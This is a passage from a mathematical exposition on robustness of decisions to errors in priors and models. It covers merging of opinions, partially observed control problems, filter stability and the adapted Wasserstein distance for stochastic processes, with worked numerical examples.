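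*Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992) extended Blackwell and Dubins's work to other kinds of merging, motivated partly by convergence to equilibrium in infinite games. *Weak merging* requires the TV distance between forecasts to tend to 0 for each fixed number of steps ahead, but not for the whole future at once. The fair coin and the uniform prior merge weakly.

In a repeated game, weak merging is enough if players discount the future. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, and the weights add up to 1. If a player's forecast of the next $k$ rounds is within $\mathrm{TV}_k$ of the truth, the player's estimate of the value of any fixed plan is off by at most

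$$\mathrm{TV}_k+\delta^k .$$

With $\delta=0.9$, the rounds after the fiftieth contribute at most 0.005. No such bound holds for a player whose payoff depends on the long-run average. For example, a bet that pays 1 if the frequency of heads tends to exactly ½ is certain to pay, but the learner with the uniform prior will always value it at 0.

The same division appears in sequence prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates it with the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which depends on every future observation. If a learner's belief gives the true distribution positive weight, strong merging makes the learner's probability for this hypothesis converge to the true probability. Weak merging would ensure convergence only for predictions about the color of the next few ravens.

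Many prediction tasks ask for even less, namely that forecasts of the next observation be good on average over time. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, study conditions for merging of this kind, in which forecasts may stay bad at an ever smaller share of the times. KL divergence is well suited to the problem, because the divergence over $n$ observations is the sum of the expected divergences of the $n$ one-step forecasts. Writing $\mathrm{TV}_t$ now for the error of the forecast of observation $t$, Pinsker's inequality gives

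$$\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}_t^2\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P^n\Vert Q^n),$$

where $P^n$ and $Q^n$ are the two beliefs about the first $n$ observations. If the prior gives the truth probability 0.001, the right-hand side never exceeds 3.5, so the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most 346, however long the sequence. For the fair coin and the uniform prior, the right-hand side grows like $\tfrac14\log n$ and is still only about 1.9 after 10,000 tosses.

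Schwartz's condition is enough for good forecasts on average. If the prior gives probability $w$ to hypotheses within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in KL, then $\mathrm{KL}(P^n\Vert Q^n)\le n\varepsilon+\log(1/w)$, so the forecasts' average squared error eventually falls below any positive level. This applies even to Barron and colleagues' striped prior. Most of the posterior probability may be on densities at TV distance ½ from the truth, but the forecast averages over very many of them, and their stripes largely cancel.

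## Acting on beliefs when the state is partly hidden

A robot choosing its next move often doesn't know exactly where it is. Control theorists model this as a *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP). In each round, a hidden state $x$ produces a sensor reading drawn from the observation channel $Q(\cdot\mid x)$. The controller chooses an action $u$ and incurs a cost $c(x,u)$, and the next state is drawn from the transition rule $T(\cdot\mid x,u)$. A policy may base each action on all earlier readings and actions. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost, where each round counts $\beta<1$ times as much as the one before. The prior $P$ is the distribution of the initial state.

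The standard method turns the problem into a fully observed one whose state is the controller's belief $z$ about the hidden state. After each action, the controller averages the transition rule over $z$ to predict the next state, then updates this prediction by Bayes's rule when the new reading arrives. The expected cost of an action is the average of $c(x,u)$ under $z$. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017), in *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost*, explain that the original problem and the fully observed one have the same lowest cost because the controller can compute every past belief from its readings and actions, and the current belief contains everything in that record that affects future costs.

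The new problem has a transition rule, $\eta(\cdot\mid z,u)$, which gives the distribution of the next belief. Suppose the state is one of two and never changes, a sensor identifies it correctly 80% of the time, and the current belief gives each state probability ½. The next belief then gives the first state probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

### Errors in the prior under total variation

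Let $J^*(P)$ be the lowest expected cost for the prior $P$, and let costs lie between 0 and $C$. Under a fixed policy, the prior determines the distribution of the whole history of states, readings and actions. Two priors pass through the same rules, so the TV distance between the two distributions of histories equals the TV distance between the priors. The policy's expected cost therefore changes by at most $C\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ in each round. Since this holds for every policy, it also holds for the lowest cost, and adding up the rounds gives

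$$\lvert J^*(P)-J^*(P')\rvert\le\frac{C}{1-\beta}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P') .$$

Kara and Yüksel prove this bound with a constant twice as large. A controller that uses the best policy for $P'$ when the true prior is $P$ loses at most twice the right-hand side. The factor of two arises because the error enters once when we evaluate that policy under $P$ and once when we compare the two lowest costs. With costs between 0 and 1, $\beta=0.9$ and a TV error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, while the total cost can reach 10. These bounds do not depend on the sensor or on how the state moves.

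### Small shifts that change what a sensor reveals

The lowest achievable cost can jump in the limit when priors converge weakly, even if the controller makes only one decision. In Kara and Yüksel's quantizer example, the sensor records only whether the state $x$ is at least ½. The controller then guesses the state, and a guess of $u$ costs $(x-u)^2$. The prior $P_n$ puts half its mass at $\tfrac12-\tfrac1n$ and half at 1. These points give different readings, so the controller can identify the state and the lowest cost is 0 for every $n$. As $n$ grows, $P_n$ converges weakly to $P$, which puts half its mass at ½ and half at 1. Both points now give the same reading, so the best guess is ¾ and the lowest cost is $(\tfrac14)^2=\tfrac1{16}$.

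A policy designed for $P_n$ does worse than this when $P$ is the true prior. It guesses 1 whenever the state is at or above the threshold, and under $P$ it always is. Half the time the state is ½, so the expected cost is $\tfrac12\cdot(\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac18$, twice the lowest possible, no matter how large $n$ is.

Another of their examples uses a sensor that reports the true state half the time and otherwise records 0, like a network that loses packets. Under $P_n$, the state is $1/n$ or 1 with equal probability. A reading of 0 then always means a lost packet, so the controller guesses the midpoint, and the lowest cost is $\tfrac18(1-\tfrac1n)^2$, which tends to ⅛. In the limit, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a reading of 0 might be the true state. The best guess after a 0 is then ⅓, and the lowest cost is ⅙. The paper gives 3/16 instead of ⅛ because it leaves out the chance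 of a lost packet when the state is $1/n$.

The correction matters because a limit of 3/16, which is more than ⅙, would contradict one of the paper's own theorems. If the channel is weakly continuous (a small change in the state changes the distribution of readings only slightly in the weak topology), the lowest cost is *upper semicontinuous*: as the approximating priors converge, their lowest costs can stay below the lowest cost for the limiting prior, but they can't stay above it by any fixed amount. The theorem assumes a bounded, continuous, nonnegative cost and a convex set of actions. Under these assumptions, continuous policies can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost. The expected cost of each continuous policy converges when the priors converge weakly, and its limit is an upper bound on the limit of the lowest costs.

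The threshold sensor isn't weakly continuous, and with it the lowest cost can instead jump down in the limit. If $P_n$ puts half its mass at 0 and half at $\tfrac12-\tfrac1n$, the sensor can't distinguish the two points, and the lowest cost tends to 1/16. In the limit the upper point reaches the threshold, so the sensor can distinguish them and the lowest cost drops to 0.

*Setwise* convergence is stricter than weak convergence but less strict than convergence in TV. $P_n$ converges setwise to $P$ if $P_n(A)$ converges to $P(A)$ for every event $A$, possibly at very different speeds for different events. The striped distributions converge setwise to the uniform distribution, because fine stripes cover about half of any event.

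Kara and Yüksel combine the stripes with a sensor that gives the exact state half the time and a uniformly random number otherwise. Under the uniform prior, the controller can't tell which readings are genuine, so it guesses halfway between the reading and ½, with a mean squared error of 1/16. Under a striped prior, a reading on an empty stripe must be random, and a reading on a filled stripe is genuine with probability ⅔. This lowers the error to about 1/18, however fine the stripes are. If the controller uses the striped-prior policy when the true prior is uniform, the error approaches 2/27 as the stripes get finer, about 19% above the lowest possible.

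| Sensor | Approximating priors | Limit of their lowest costs | Lowest cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at ½ | ½ at $\tfrac12-\tfrac1n$, ½ at 1 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Threshold at ½ | ½ at 0, ½ at $\tfrac12-\tfrac1n$ | 1/16 | 0 |
| Exact or lost | ½ at $\tfrac1n$, ½ at 1 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Exact or random | stripes | 1/18 | 1/16 |

### Noisy sensors

All four failures occur only when the sensor responds abruptly to the state. Kara and Yüksel rule this out by assuming that the channel is continuous in TV, meaning that the TV distance between $Q(\cdot\mid x_k)$ and $Q(\cdot\mid x)$ goes to 0 whenever $x_k$ converges to $x$. If the cost is also bounded and continuous and the set of actions is compact, then when the priors $P_n$ converge weakly, the lowest costs converge and the loss from using a policy designed for $P_n$ goes to 0.

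Under stronger assumptions we can also bound the size of the change. Suppose the cost changes by at most $k$ per unit of distance between states, and the distribution of readings changes by at most $\ell$ in TV. Take two initial states a distance $d$ apart and apply the same policy to both. The different states change the expected cost by at most $kd$, and the different readings change it by at most $C\ell d$. The expected cost is therefore a Lipschitz function of the initial state, with the same constant for every policy, and for a single decision

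$$\lvert J^*(P)-J^*(P')\rvert\le(k+C\ell)\,W_1(P,P') .$$

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothing bound gives $\ell=1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. This constant grows as the sensor becomes more precise, which weakens the guarantee.

In the quantizer example, suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added before the comparison with ½. The lowest cost is then 0.0410 when the lower point is at 0.49 and 0.0417 when it is at 0.5, compared with 0 and 0.0625 without noise. The noise lowers the cost at 0.5 because the sensor now sometimes gives a reading that rules out a state of 1.

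The cost has to be bounded, even if the sensor is uninformative. If the prior has all its mass at 0 and we move $1/(2n)$ of it to each of $\sqrt n$ and $-\sqrt n$, the best guess is still 0, but its expected squared error is 1 for every $n$, compared with 0 for the original prior. Kara and Yüksel use a similar example against weak convergence. In this version the TV and $W_1$ distances between the new prior and the original also go to 0 as $n$ grows, so convergence in either distance is not enough when the cost is unbounded.

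### Plugging in an estimated prior

Suppose a controller uses an empirical distribution as its prior. If the channel is continuous in total variation, weak convergence of the empirical distributions is enough to ensure that the cost of the controller's policy converges to the lowest possible cost with probability 1 as the sample grows.

The sensor that is exact half the time shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the true prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and the controller uses the empirical distribution of a sample as its prior. This prior allows only the sampled values. A new state almost surely differs from all of them, so the controller treats every reading as random and guesses the sample mean. As the sample grows, its mean squared error tends to 1/12, the same as with no sensor, compared with 1/16 for the best policy. The error predicted from the empirical prior is only about 1/24,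 because under that prior half of the readings identify the state exactly. More data doesn't help, but smoothing the sample into a histogram does, because the histogram converges to the true prior in TV.

Kara and Yüksel also consider allowing only policies that are Lipschitz in the reading, which makes a weakly continuous channel sufficient. They call this restriction artificial because the best policy may not be Lipschitz.

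### Many rounds

Over many rounds, the controller also needs the transition rule to be weakly continuous in the state and action. Together with the earlier assumptions about the sensor, costs and actions, this makes the lowest discounted cost continuous in the prior under weak convergence, but the convergence can be very slow. Suppose the state doubles in every round, the sensor is uninformative, and the cost is the squared distance between the action and the state, with the state cut off at −1 and 1. If the state starts at 0, the lowest cost is 0. If it starts at $2^{-20}$ or $-2^{-20}$ with equal probability, the best action is always 0, and after 20 rounds the cost is 1 per round. With $\beta=0.9$ the total discounted cost is 1.26, although the priors are less than a millionth apart in $W_1$.

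Without discounting, continuity fails altogether. The long-run average cost in this example is 1 for every nonzero starting distance and 0 when the state starts at 0. (The cost in Kara and Yüksel's version treats large positive and large negative states alike, so the controller could avoid it by always choosing −1. Cutting the state off at −1 and 1 fixes this.)

### How beliefs move

The continuity of $\eta$, the transition rule for beliefs, decides whether standard methods for fully observed problems work. It is *weakly continuous* if small changes in the current belief and the action, measured in the weak topology, lead to small changes in the distribution of the next belief. Demirci and colleagues review two sets of assumptions that guarantee this:

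- The state's transition rule is weakly continuous in the state and action, and the channel is continuous in TV.
- The state's transition rule is continuous in TV, and the channel does not depend on the action. The channel may then have steps.

Under the second set of assumptions, a threshold sensor causes no trouble if, for example, the state moves with Gaussian noise. The noise gives the predicted state a smooth distribution before each reading, so a small shift moves very little probability across the threshold.

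The condition that the channel doesn't depend on the action is necessary. Suppose there are two hidden states that never change. If the action is $1/n$, readings fall on the odd-numbered stripes in one state and on the even-numbered stripes in the other. If the action is 0, readings are uniform in both states. As $n$ grows, the channel converges setwise to the uninformative channel at action 0. But a reading under any action $1/n$ reveals the state, while a reading under action 0 leaves the belief unchanged.

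Requiring $\eta$ to be continuous in a stricter sense would exclude ordinary problems. Saldi and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts at a known position 0 and moves by exactly $1/k$. Its next belief is a point mass at $1/k$. As $k$ grows, this belief converges weakly to a point mass at 0, which is the belief after not moving, but the distribution of the next belief doesn't converge setwise.

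Weak continuity is enough to justify computing with a finite number of beliefs. Saldi and colleagues choose a finite set of beliefs such that every belief is close to one of them in a metric for weak convergence, solve the finite problem, and apply the resulting policy to the original one. As the set gets finer, the policy's cost converges to the lowest possible cost. They point out that methods that measure closeness in KL need much stricter assumptions, since a finite set of beliefs can rarely come close to all the others in KL.

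The set of beliefs can be very large. With ten hidden states, there are 92,378 beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 0.1, and some beliefs are at TV distance 0.25 from the nearest of these. With multiples of 0.01, that distance falls to 0.025, but the set contains about four trillion beliefs. The theorem also doesn't establish how fine the set has to be for a given loss.

### Errors in the model

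Demirci and colleagues do give numerical bounds, for a controller whose model of the transitions and the sensor is slightly wrong. Let $\tau$ be the largest TV error in the distribution of the next state, over all states and actions, and let $\kappa$ be the largest TV error in the distribution of readings. To compare two distributions of the next belief, use the Wasserstein distance and let the cost of moving mass from one belief to another be the $W_1$ distance between them. If the state space has diameter $D$, the distance between the true $\eta$ and the model's is at most

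$$3D(\tau+\kappa) .$$

This follows from the averaging argument for Bayes's rule. The joint distribution of the next state and the reading changes by at most $\tau+\kappa$ in TV. The posterior therefore changes by at most $2(\tau+\kappa)$ in TV on average over the readings, and so by at most $2D(\tau+\kappa)$ in $W_1$. The readings also have slightly different probabilities under the two models, which moves at most $\tau+\kappa$ of the mass to other beliefs, each at most $D$ away. An example by Demirci and colleagues shows that no constant below $2D$ is enough in general.

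If both channels are Lipschitz in TV with constant $\ell$, the transition error can be measured in $W_1$ instead. Let $w$ be its largest value. The bound becomes

$$(1+3D\ell)\,w+3D\kappa .$$

An error of $w$ in the next state changes the distribution of readings by at most $\ell w$ in TV, so $\ell w$ replaces $\tau$. The extra $w$ accounts for the shift in the state itself.

A small sensor error in $W_1$ doesn't guarantee a small error in the next belief, even if the channels are Lipschitz. Suppose there are two hidden states a distance of 1 apart that never change, and the true sensor gives uniform readings in both. Suppose also that the range of readings is divided into equal numbered stripes, and the model's sensor gives uniform readings over the odd stripes in one state and the even stripes in the other. As the stripes get narrower, the $W_1$ distance between the two sensors goes to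 zero. But a controller that starts with equal probabilities becomes certain of the state after one reading from the model's sensor and learns nothing from the true sensor, so the distance between the two distributions of the next belief stays at ½.

$W_1$ also cannot replace TV for the transition error when the sensor has a step. Suppose the next state is 0 or ½, each with probability ½, and the model replaces ½ with $\tfrac12-\tfrac1n$. The $W_1$ error is $1/(2n)$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows. A sensor that reports whether the state is at least ½ can distinguish the two true states but not the model's two states, which are both below ½. The distance between the true and modeled distributions of the next belief is ¼ for every $n$.

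### Forgetting a wrong initial belief

An error in the belief carries over into the next round, where it can grow or shrink. Suppose two controllers see the same readings and take the same actions, but start from different priors. Only one prior is correct. *Filter stability* is the property that their beliefs approach each other over time. Demirci and colleagues show that the expected $W_1$ distance between the beliefs is multiplied by at most a constant $K$ in each round, so the wrong prior is forgotten at a geometric rate if $K<1$. They give two formulas for $K$:

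- If the distribution of the next state changes by at most $a$ in TV per unit of distance between current states, then $K=aD(1+2s)$, where $s$ is the largest TV distance between the distributions of readings in any two states.
- If the distribution of the next state changes by at most $\theta<1$ in $W_1$ per unit of distance, and the channel is Lipschitz in TV with constant $\ell$, then $K=\theta(1+3D\ell)$.

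For example, suppose there are two states, a distance of 1 apart. The state switches with probability 0.3 each round, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. Then $a=0.4$ and $s=0.6$, so $K=0.88$.

A related result bounds the expected TV distance between the beliefs after $t$ rounds. Let $r$ be the largest TV distance between the next-state distributions from any two current states under the same action. If $r(1+s)<1$, and the wrong prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true one, then the expected distance is at most $(r(1+s))^t$. In the two-state example this is $0.64^t$, or about 0.012 after ten rounds.

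These conditions can be hard to meet. If the state lies between 0 and 1 and moves with truncated Gaussian noise, the first formula guarantees $K<1$ for every sensor only when the noise has a standard deviation above about 1.2, which is more than the length of the interval. An informative sensor also makes both bounds worse, because it has a larger $s$, even though a perfect sensor can make both controllers certain of the true state after one reading. The bounds describe forgetting that comes from the random movement of the state and don't cover cases in which the data alone correct the prior. If the state never changes and the sensor is uninformative, neither happens, so $K=1$ and the two controllers disagree forever.

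### Knowing the true model and updating with a wrong one

Demirci and colleagues separate two ways of using a policy designed for an approximate model. In one, the controller knows the true model but found the policy by solving a simpler one, perhaps because the true model was too hard to solve. It updates its beliefs correctly, so apart from a wrong prior, the only error is in the policy. In the other, the controller knows only the approximate model and also uses it to update its beliefs. Each update then adds a new error of at most $2D(\tau+\kappa)$ on average. Errors from earlier rounds shrink by the factor $K$, so if $K<1$ the expected belief error in the long run is at most

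$$\frac{2D(\tau+\kappa)}{1-K} .$$

In the two-state example, a controller whose model sets the sensor's accuracy at 81% instead of the correct 80% has $\tau=0$ and $\kappa=0.01$. The long-run average error in its probability for the first state is then at most 0.17.

The bounds on the extra cost require that $\beta K<1$ and that the cost is Lipschitz in the state with constant $k$. The lowest expected cost is then a Lipschitz function of the belief, with constant $L=k/(1-\beta K)$. In the doubling-state example, $K=2$ and $\beta K=1.8$, so the first condition fails, and a tiny error in the prior had a large effect.

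When the controller updates correctly from the right prior, the extra cost is at most

$$\frac{2\beta L}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the bound on the error in $\eta$ from above. If the approximate model also meets the condition on $K$, a better bound has only one factor of $1-\beta$ in the denominator. The table gives the number that multiplies $\Delta$ in the two-state example, with $\beta=0.9$, costs between 0 and 1, and the right prior.

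| Controller updates its beliefs with | No condition on the approximate model | Approximate model also has $K=0.88$ |
|---|---|---|
| the true model | 865 | 87 |
| the approximate model | 1,328 | 549 |

The total cost can't exceed 10, so a bound with a factor of 865 is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 0.012, which requires $\tau+\kappa$ to be below about 0.004. With a factor of 87, $\tau+\kappa$ can be as large as 0.038. The real loss may be much smaller than either bound. In the right-hand column, most of the bound for a controller with the wrong model comes from errors in its beliefs.

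A wrong prior adds a term proportional to its TV distance from the true prior. This term disappears for the long-run average cost if $K<1$ for both models, because the prior's effect on the controller's beliefs eventually fades and the early rounds don't affect the average.

### Finite grids

Dividing the state space into cells gives a finite model that a computer can solve. Demirci and colleagues build it by averaging the transition rule over each cell and then moving all the probability in a cell to one representative point. If no cell is wider than $h$, the averaging changes the distribution of the next state by at most $\theta h$ in $W_1$, and the move changes it by at most $h$. So $w\le(\theta+1)h$, and the bound on the extra cost shrinks in proportion to $h$. If the next state has a continuous distribution, $\tau$ is 1 for every grid, so the bound with $\tau$ is of no use.

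An engineer can round the sensor readings without running into the same problem, even though the sensor error has to be small in TV. A rounded reading carries exactly the same information as a reading drawn at random from within its cell, so Demirci and colleagues analyze a sensor that spreads each cell's probability evenly over the cell. If the density of the readings is Lipschitz, this sensor approaches the original one in TV as the cells shrink.

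Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, the sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and each move brings any two states 20 times closer together, so that $\theta=0.05$ and $K=0.65$. Costs lie between 0 and 1, with $k=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, and the controller updates its beliefs with the grid model. The extra cost is then at most 7.5 out of a possible 10 with 1,000 cells, and at most 0.75 with 10,000 cells. The better bound doesn't apply because the grid model's transition rule jumps at cell boundaries, so neither formula gives it a finite $K$. If the dynamics pull states together less strongly, $\beta K$ can exceed 1, and the numerical guarantee no longer holds. The result of Saldi and colleagues still applies then, but it gives no rate.

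## Information that arrives over time

A *stochastic process* is a random sequence $X_1,\dots,X_T$, such as the monthly prices of a stock, and its *law* is the distribution of the whole path. We can compare two laws in $W_1$ by treating each path as a single point and taking the distance between two paths to be the sum of their distances at each step. This works for someone who commits to an action before the process starts, but not for someone who acts partway through, because a tiny change in the early values can change how well the later values can be predicted from them. Similar failures in the previous section came from a fixed observation channel, but here they occur even though the decision-maker sees every value exactly.

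### Close paths, different information

The *plain* and *leaky* processes each take two values, the second of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the plain process, the first value is always 0. In the leaky process, the first value is $1/n$ if the second will be 1, and $-1/n$ if it will be −1. Pairing paths with the same second value moves each path by $1/n$. No coupling moves the paths less on average, because the first values always differ by $1/n$, so $W_1=1/n$.

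After the first step, a gambler can bet on the sign of the second value, winning 1 for a right guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. The bet is worth 1 in the leaky process for every $n$, and 0 in the plain one. As $n$ grows, the leaky process converges to the plain one in $W_1$, but the value of the bet doesn't converge to 0.

*Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues, 2020) points out that any process is a weak limit of processes whose first value determines all the others. If the values are real numbers, one way to build such a process is to encode the rest of the path in distant decimal places of the first value.

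A policy designed for a nearby model can also do badly in the true one. *Dynamic data generation and dynamic portfolio selection* (Aghapour, Bayraktar and Yuan, 2025) gives an example in which a stock's price starts at 1, stays there for one period, and then becomes 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. An investor with wealth 1 wants to maximize expected final wealth minus half its variance. The best choice is not to buy the stock, which gives an objective value of 1.

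In the investor's model, the price stays still in the first period with probability $1/n^2$, then ends at 2 with probability ¾ and at 0 with probability ¼. Otherwise, it first rises or falls by $1/n$, then ends at 2 or 1 after a rise, and at 1 or 0 after a fall. The $W_2$ distance (the square root of the least average squared distance) between the model and the truth is at most $1.23/n$. For large $n$, the investor's best policy under the model is to buy about one share if the price hasn't moved. In the true process, the price never moves in the first period, so the investor always buys, and the value drops to about 0.75.

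### Matching only on what is known so far

$W_1$ is small in the two-step example because its coupling pairs the leaky path $(1/n,1)$ with the plain path $(0,1)$. Nobody watching the plain process could carry out this pairing step by step, because choosing between $1/n$ and $-1/n$ at the first step requires already knowing the second value.

A coupling is *causal* from $X$ to $Y$ if, given $X_1,\dots,X_t$, the later values of $X$ carry no further information about $Y_1,\dots,Y_t$. It is *bicausal* if this also holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. The **adapted Wasserstein distance**, or nested distance, allows only bicausal couplings:

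$$\mathrm{AW}(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{bicausal}}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\lvert X_t-Y_t\rvert .$$

With fewer couplings to choose from, AW is never smaller than $W_1$. For two steps it equals

$$\mathrm{AW}(P,Q)=\inf\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lvert X_1-Y_1\rvert+W_1(P_{X_1},Q_{Y_1})\bigr],$$

where the infimum runs over couplings of the first values, and $P_x$ is the distribution of the second value given that the first is $x$.

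In the example, the first values always differ by $1/n$. After the first step, the second value is certain in the leaky process but equally likely to be 1 or −1 in the plain one. Turning a point mass at 1 into this even split means moving half the mass a distance of 2, so the $W_1$ distance between the conditional distributions is 1. Adding the two distances gives $\mathrm{AW}=1+1/n$.

Both directions of causality matter. The coupling that pairs equal second values is causal from the leaky process to the plain one, because the plain process's first value is always 0. The distance would therefore still be $1/n$ if we required causality only in that direction. Requiring it from the plain process to the leaky one raises the distance to $1+1/n$.

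To see why AW protects decisions, suppose a decision-maker watches a process and chooses when to stop, at a cost that is Lipschitz in the values so far, with constant $L$. Let $v(P)$ be the lowest expected cost under $P$. Take the best stopping rule for $Q$ and a bicausal coupling of $P$ and $Q$. While watching a path $X$ from $P$, the decision-maker can generate a companion path $Y$ from $Q$ one step at a time, because drawing $Y_t$ requires only the values of $X$ so far. Stopping when the rule would stop on $Y$ costs at most $L$ times the average distance between the paths more than $v(Q)$. This is a randomized rule for $X$, and randomizing can't beat the best ordinary rule. Exchanging the processes gives the other half of

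$$\lvert v(P)-v(Q)\rvert\le L\cdot\mathrm{AW}(P,Q).$$

The same argument applies to the bet, where the bound is $1+1/n$ and the true difference is 1. *Nested Optimal Transport Distances* (Bontorno and Hou, 2025) collects similar results for hedging, investing and minimizing risk.

The ordinary Wasserstein distance is enough if the policy is fixed and depends smoothly on the observations. Aghapour and colleagues prove this for policies that are Lipschitz in the investor's wealth and the prices so far. In the leaky process, a gambler whose stake is a Lipschitz function of the first value, with constant $L$, can earn at most $L/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Comparing a policy with the best possible one requires AW, because the best policy may change sharply in response to a tiny signal.

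### One topology from several fields

Researchers in several fields encountered this problem independently. In probability theory, Aldous (1981) required weak convergence of the process together with its *prediction process*, the sequence of conditional distributions of the whole path given the values observed so far. In economics, Hellwig (1996) required weak convergence, at each time, of the joint distribution of the history up to that time and the conditional distribution of what follows. Pflug and Pichler developed the nested distance for multistage optimization problems.

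Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019), in *All Adapted Topologies are Equal*, prove that these definitions give the same topology when the number of steps is fixed and finite and the values lie in a complete, separable space with a bounded metric. They also show that this is the coarsest topology that makes the value continuous for every optimal stopping problem whose stopping cost is bounded and depends continuously on the values so far. If the metric is unbounded, convergence in AW also requires the average size of the path to converge, as with $W_1$.

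On a bounded space, convergence in TV implies convergence in AW. Suppose there are two steps and any two paths are at most $D$ apart. We can couple the first values so that they agree as often as possible, then do the same for the second values. The first values differ with probability at most TV, and the conditional distributions of the second value differ by at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ on average, by the averaging argument for Bayes's rule. So $\mathrm{AW}\le 3D\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. Closeness in TV would therefore give the same guarantees for decisions, but approximations built from grids or samples usually can't get close to a continuous process in TV.

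The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker knows only the process's own past. A limit of the leaky processes would break this assumption. The AW distance between the versions with parameters $n$ and $m$ is $\lvert 1/n-1/m\rvert$, so they get arbitrarily close to one another as $n$ and $m$ grow, but no process is their limit. The limit would need a first value of 0 together with advance knowledge of the coin, which can't be deduced from that value. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues describe a larger space, of *nested distributions*, that includes such limits. *Adapted Topologies and Higher Rank Signatures* (2020) places the adapted topology at rank 1 of a hierarchy in which weak convergence has rank 0.

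### Learning a process from sample paths

The empirical distribution of $N$ sampled paths generally doesn't converge to the true distribution in AW. If the first value has a density, no two sampled paths share it, so under the empirical distribution the first value determines the whole path. When a path consists of two independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, AW compares a point mass at a random position with a uniform distribution at the second step. The average $W_1$ distance between them is ⅓, so AW tends to ⅓ instead of 0.

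Backhoff and colleagues show the effect on decisions with a price that follows a random walk, starting at 0 and taking two independent standard normal steps. A buyer must buy after either the first or the second step. Under the true distribution, the expected price paid is 0 whatever the buyer does. Under the empirical distribution, the first price identifies the path, so the buyer can always pay the lower of the two prices, and the expected price paid tends to −0.40 instead of 0 as the sample grows.

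Backhoff and colleagues' remedy, the *adapted empirical distribution*, divides the space of values into a grid of cubic cells and moves every sampled value to the center of its cell. Many paths then share the same early values, so the conditional distributions average over several continuations. With 1,000 paths of two values between 0 and 1, the cells have width 0.1. If the first value is uniform, each cell contains the first value of about 100 paths. Backhoff and colleagues prove that the AW error goes to 0 with probability 1 for every process on the unit cube. *Convergence of Adapted Empirical Measures on $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Acciaio and Hou, 2022) extends the result to unbounded values.

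For a rate, the conditional distribution of the next value has to be Lipschitz in the past, measured in $W_1$. If each value has $d$ coordinates, the expected AW error is then at most a constant times

$$\begin{cases}N^{-1/(T+1)}& d=1\\ N^{-1/(2T)}\log(N+1)& d=2\\ N^{-1/(dT)}& d\ge3.\end{cases}$$

The rate for $d=1$ comes from balancing two errors. Grouping values into cells of width $h$ shifts them by about $h$. After $T-1$ steps, about $Nh^{T-1}$ paths share a history, so the conditional distribution of the last value has an error of about $(Nh^{T-1})^{-1/2}$. The two errors are equal when $h=N^{-1/(T+1)}$. For $d\ge3$, the rate equals the ordinary $W_1$ rate for whole paths.

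In a *Markov* process, the next value depends on the past only through the current value. The estimator can then pool all paths that are in the same cell at time $t$, whatever their earlier history. For $d=1$, the rate becomes $N^{-1/3}$ for any number of steps. The table gives the number of paths needed for an error of 0.1 when $d=1$, ignoring logarithms and constants, which can depend on $T$.

| Steps | $W_1$, empirical | AW, adapted empirical | AW, Markov version |
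|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | $10^5$ | $10^6$ | 1,000 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{11}$ | 1,000 |

These rates assume independent sample paths. Mirmominov and Wiesel (2025), in *Convergence of the adapted empirical measure for mixing observations*, prove convergence for dependent paths too, if the dependence is weak enough.

Smoothness also helps. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the first value of the leaky process, with $n=100$. The gambler now has to distinguish two bell curves whose centers are 0.02 apart, so the bet is worth only 0.08. *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (Acciaio, Hou and Pammer, 2025) bounds AW in terms of the ordinary Wasserstein distance for smooth laws. For very smooth densities, the error of the paper's kernel estimator shrinks almost as fast as $N^{-1/2}$.

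### Generative models and reinforcement learning

Bontorno and Hou propose the nested distance as a standard for judging models that generate financial time series. One of their tests uses a *fake Brownian motion*. Its paths look like those of Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time), but its value at a small time $\delta$ is exactly $\sqrt\delta$ times its value at time 1. If we compare only the values at times $\delta=0.01$ and 1, the squared $W_2$ distance between the real and fake processes is 0.018, while the squared adapted distance is 1.8. If the fake process were a stock price, a trader who saw it at time 0.01 could make an average profit of 0.72 by buying or selling one share, compared with 0 for real Brownian motion.

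Aghapour and colleagues train a diffusion model (which turns noise into data step by step) to generate prices one period at a time, each conditional on the prices so far. They bound the model's error in the squared-cost version of AW and train a reinforcement learning agent on the generated prices. In a test on ten US industry portfolios from March 2010 to February 2025, the agent earned 18.8% a year, and its ratio of return to volatility was 1.22. Investing equally in all ten earned 13.3%, with a ratio of 0.88. An agent trained on a generator that uses only one month of past prices earned 12.6%.

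The test is limited evidence for the adapted distance because it used a single random seed, ignored transaction costs, and didn't include a generator that draws whole paths at once. The error bound is also too weak to explain the result. One of its terms is the training error times a factor above 1, all raised to the power $1/2^{T-1}$. At the test's 12-month horizon ($T = 12$), that power turns an error of one millionth into 0.993. Aghapour and colleagues obtain a much better bound for Markov processes that bring different starting values closer together.

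In reinforcement learning, the same distance already existed under another name. A *bisimulation metric* treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to close states:

$$d(x,y)=\lvert r(x)-r(y)\rvert+\beta\,W_d(P_x,P_y).$$

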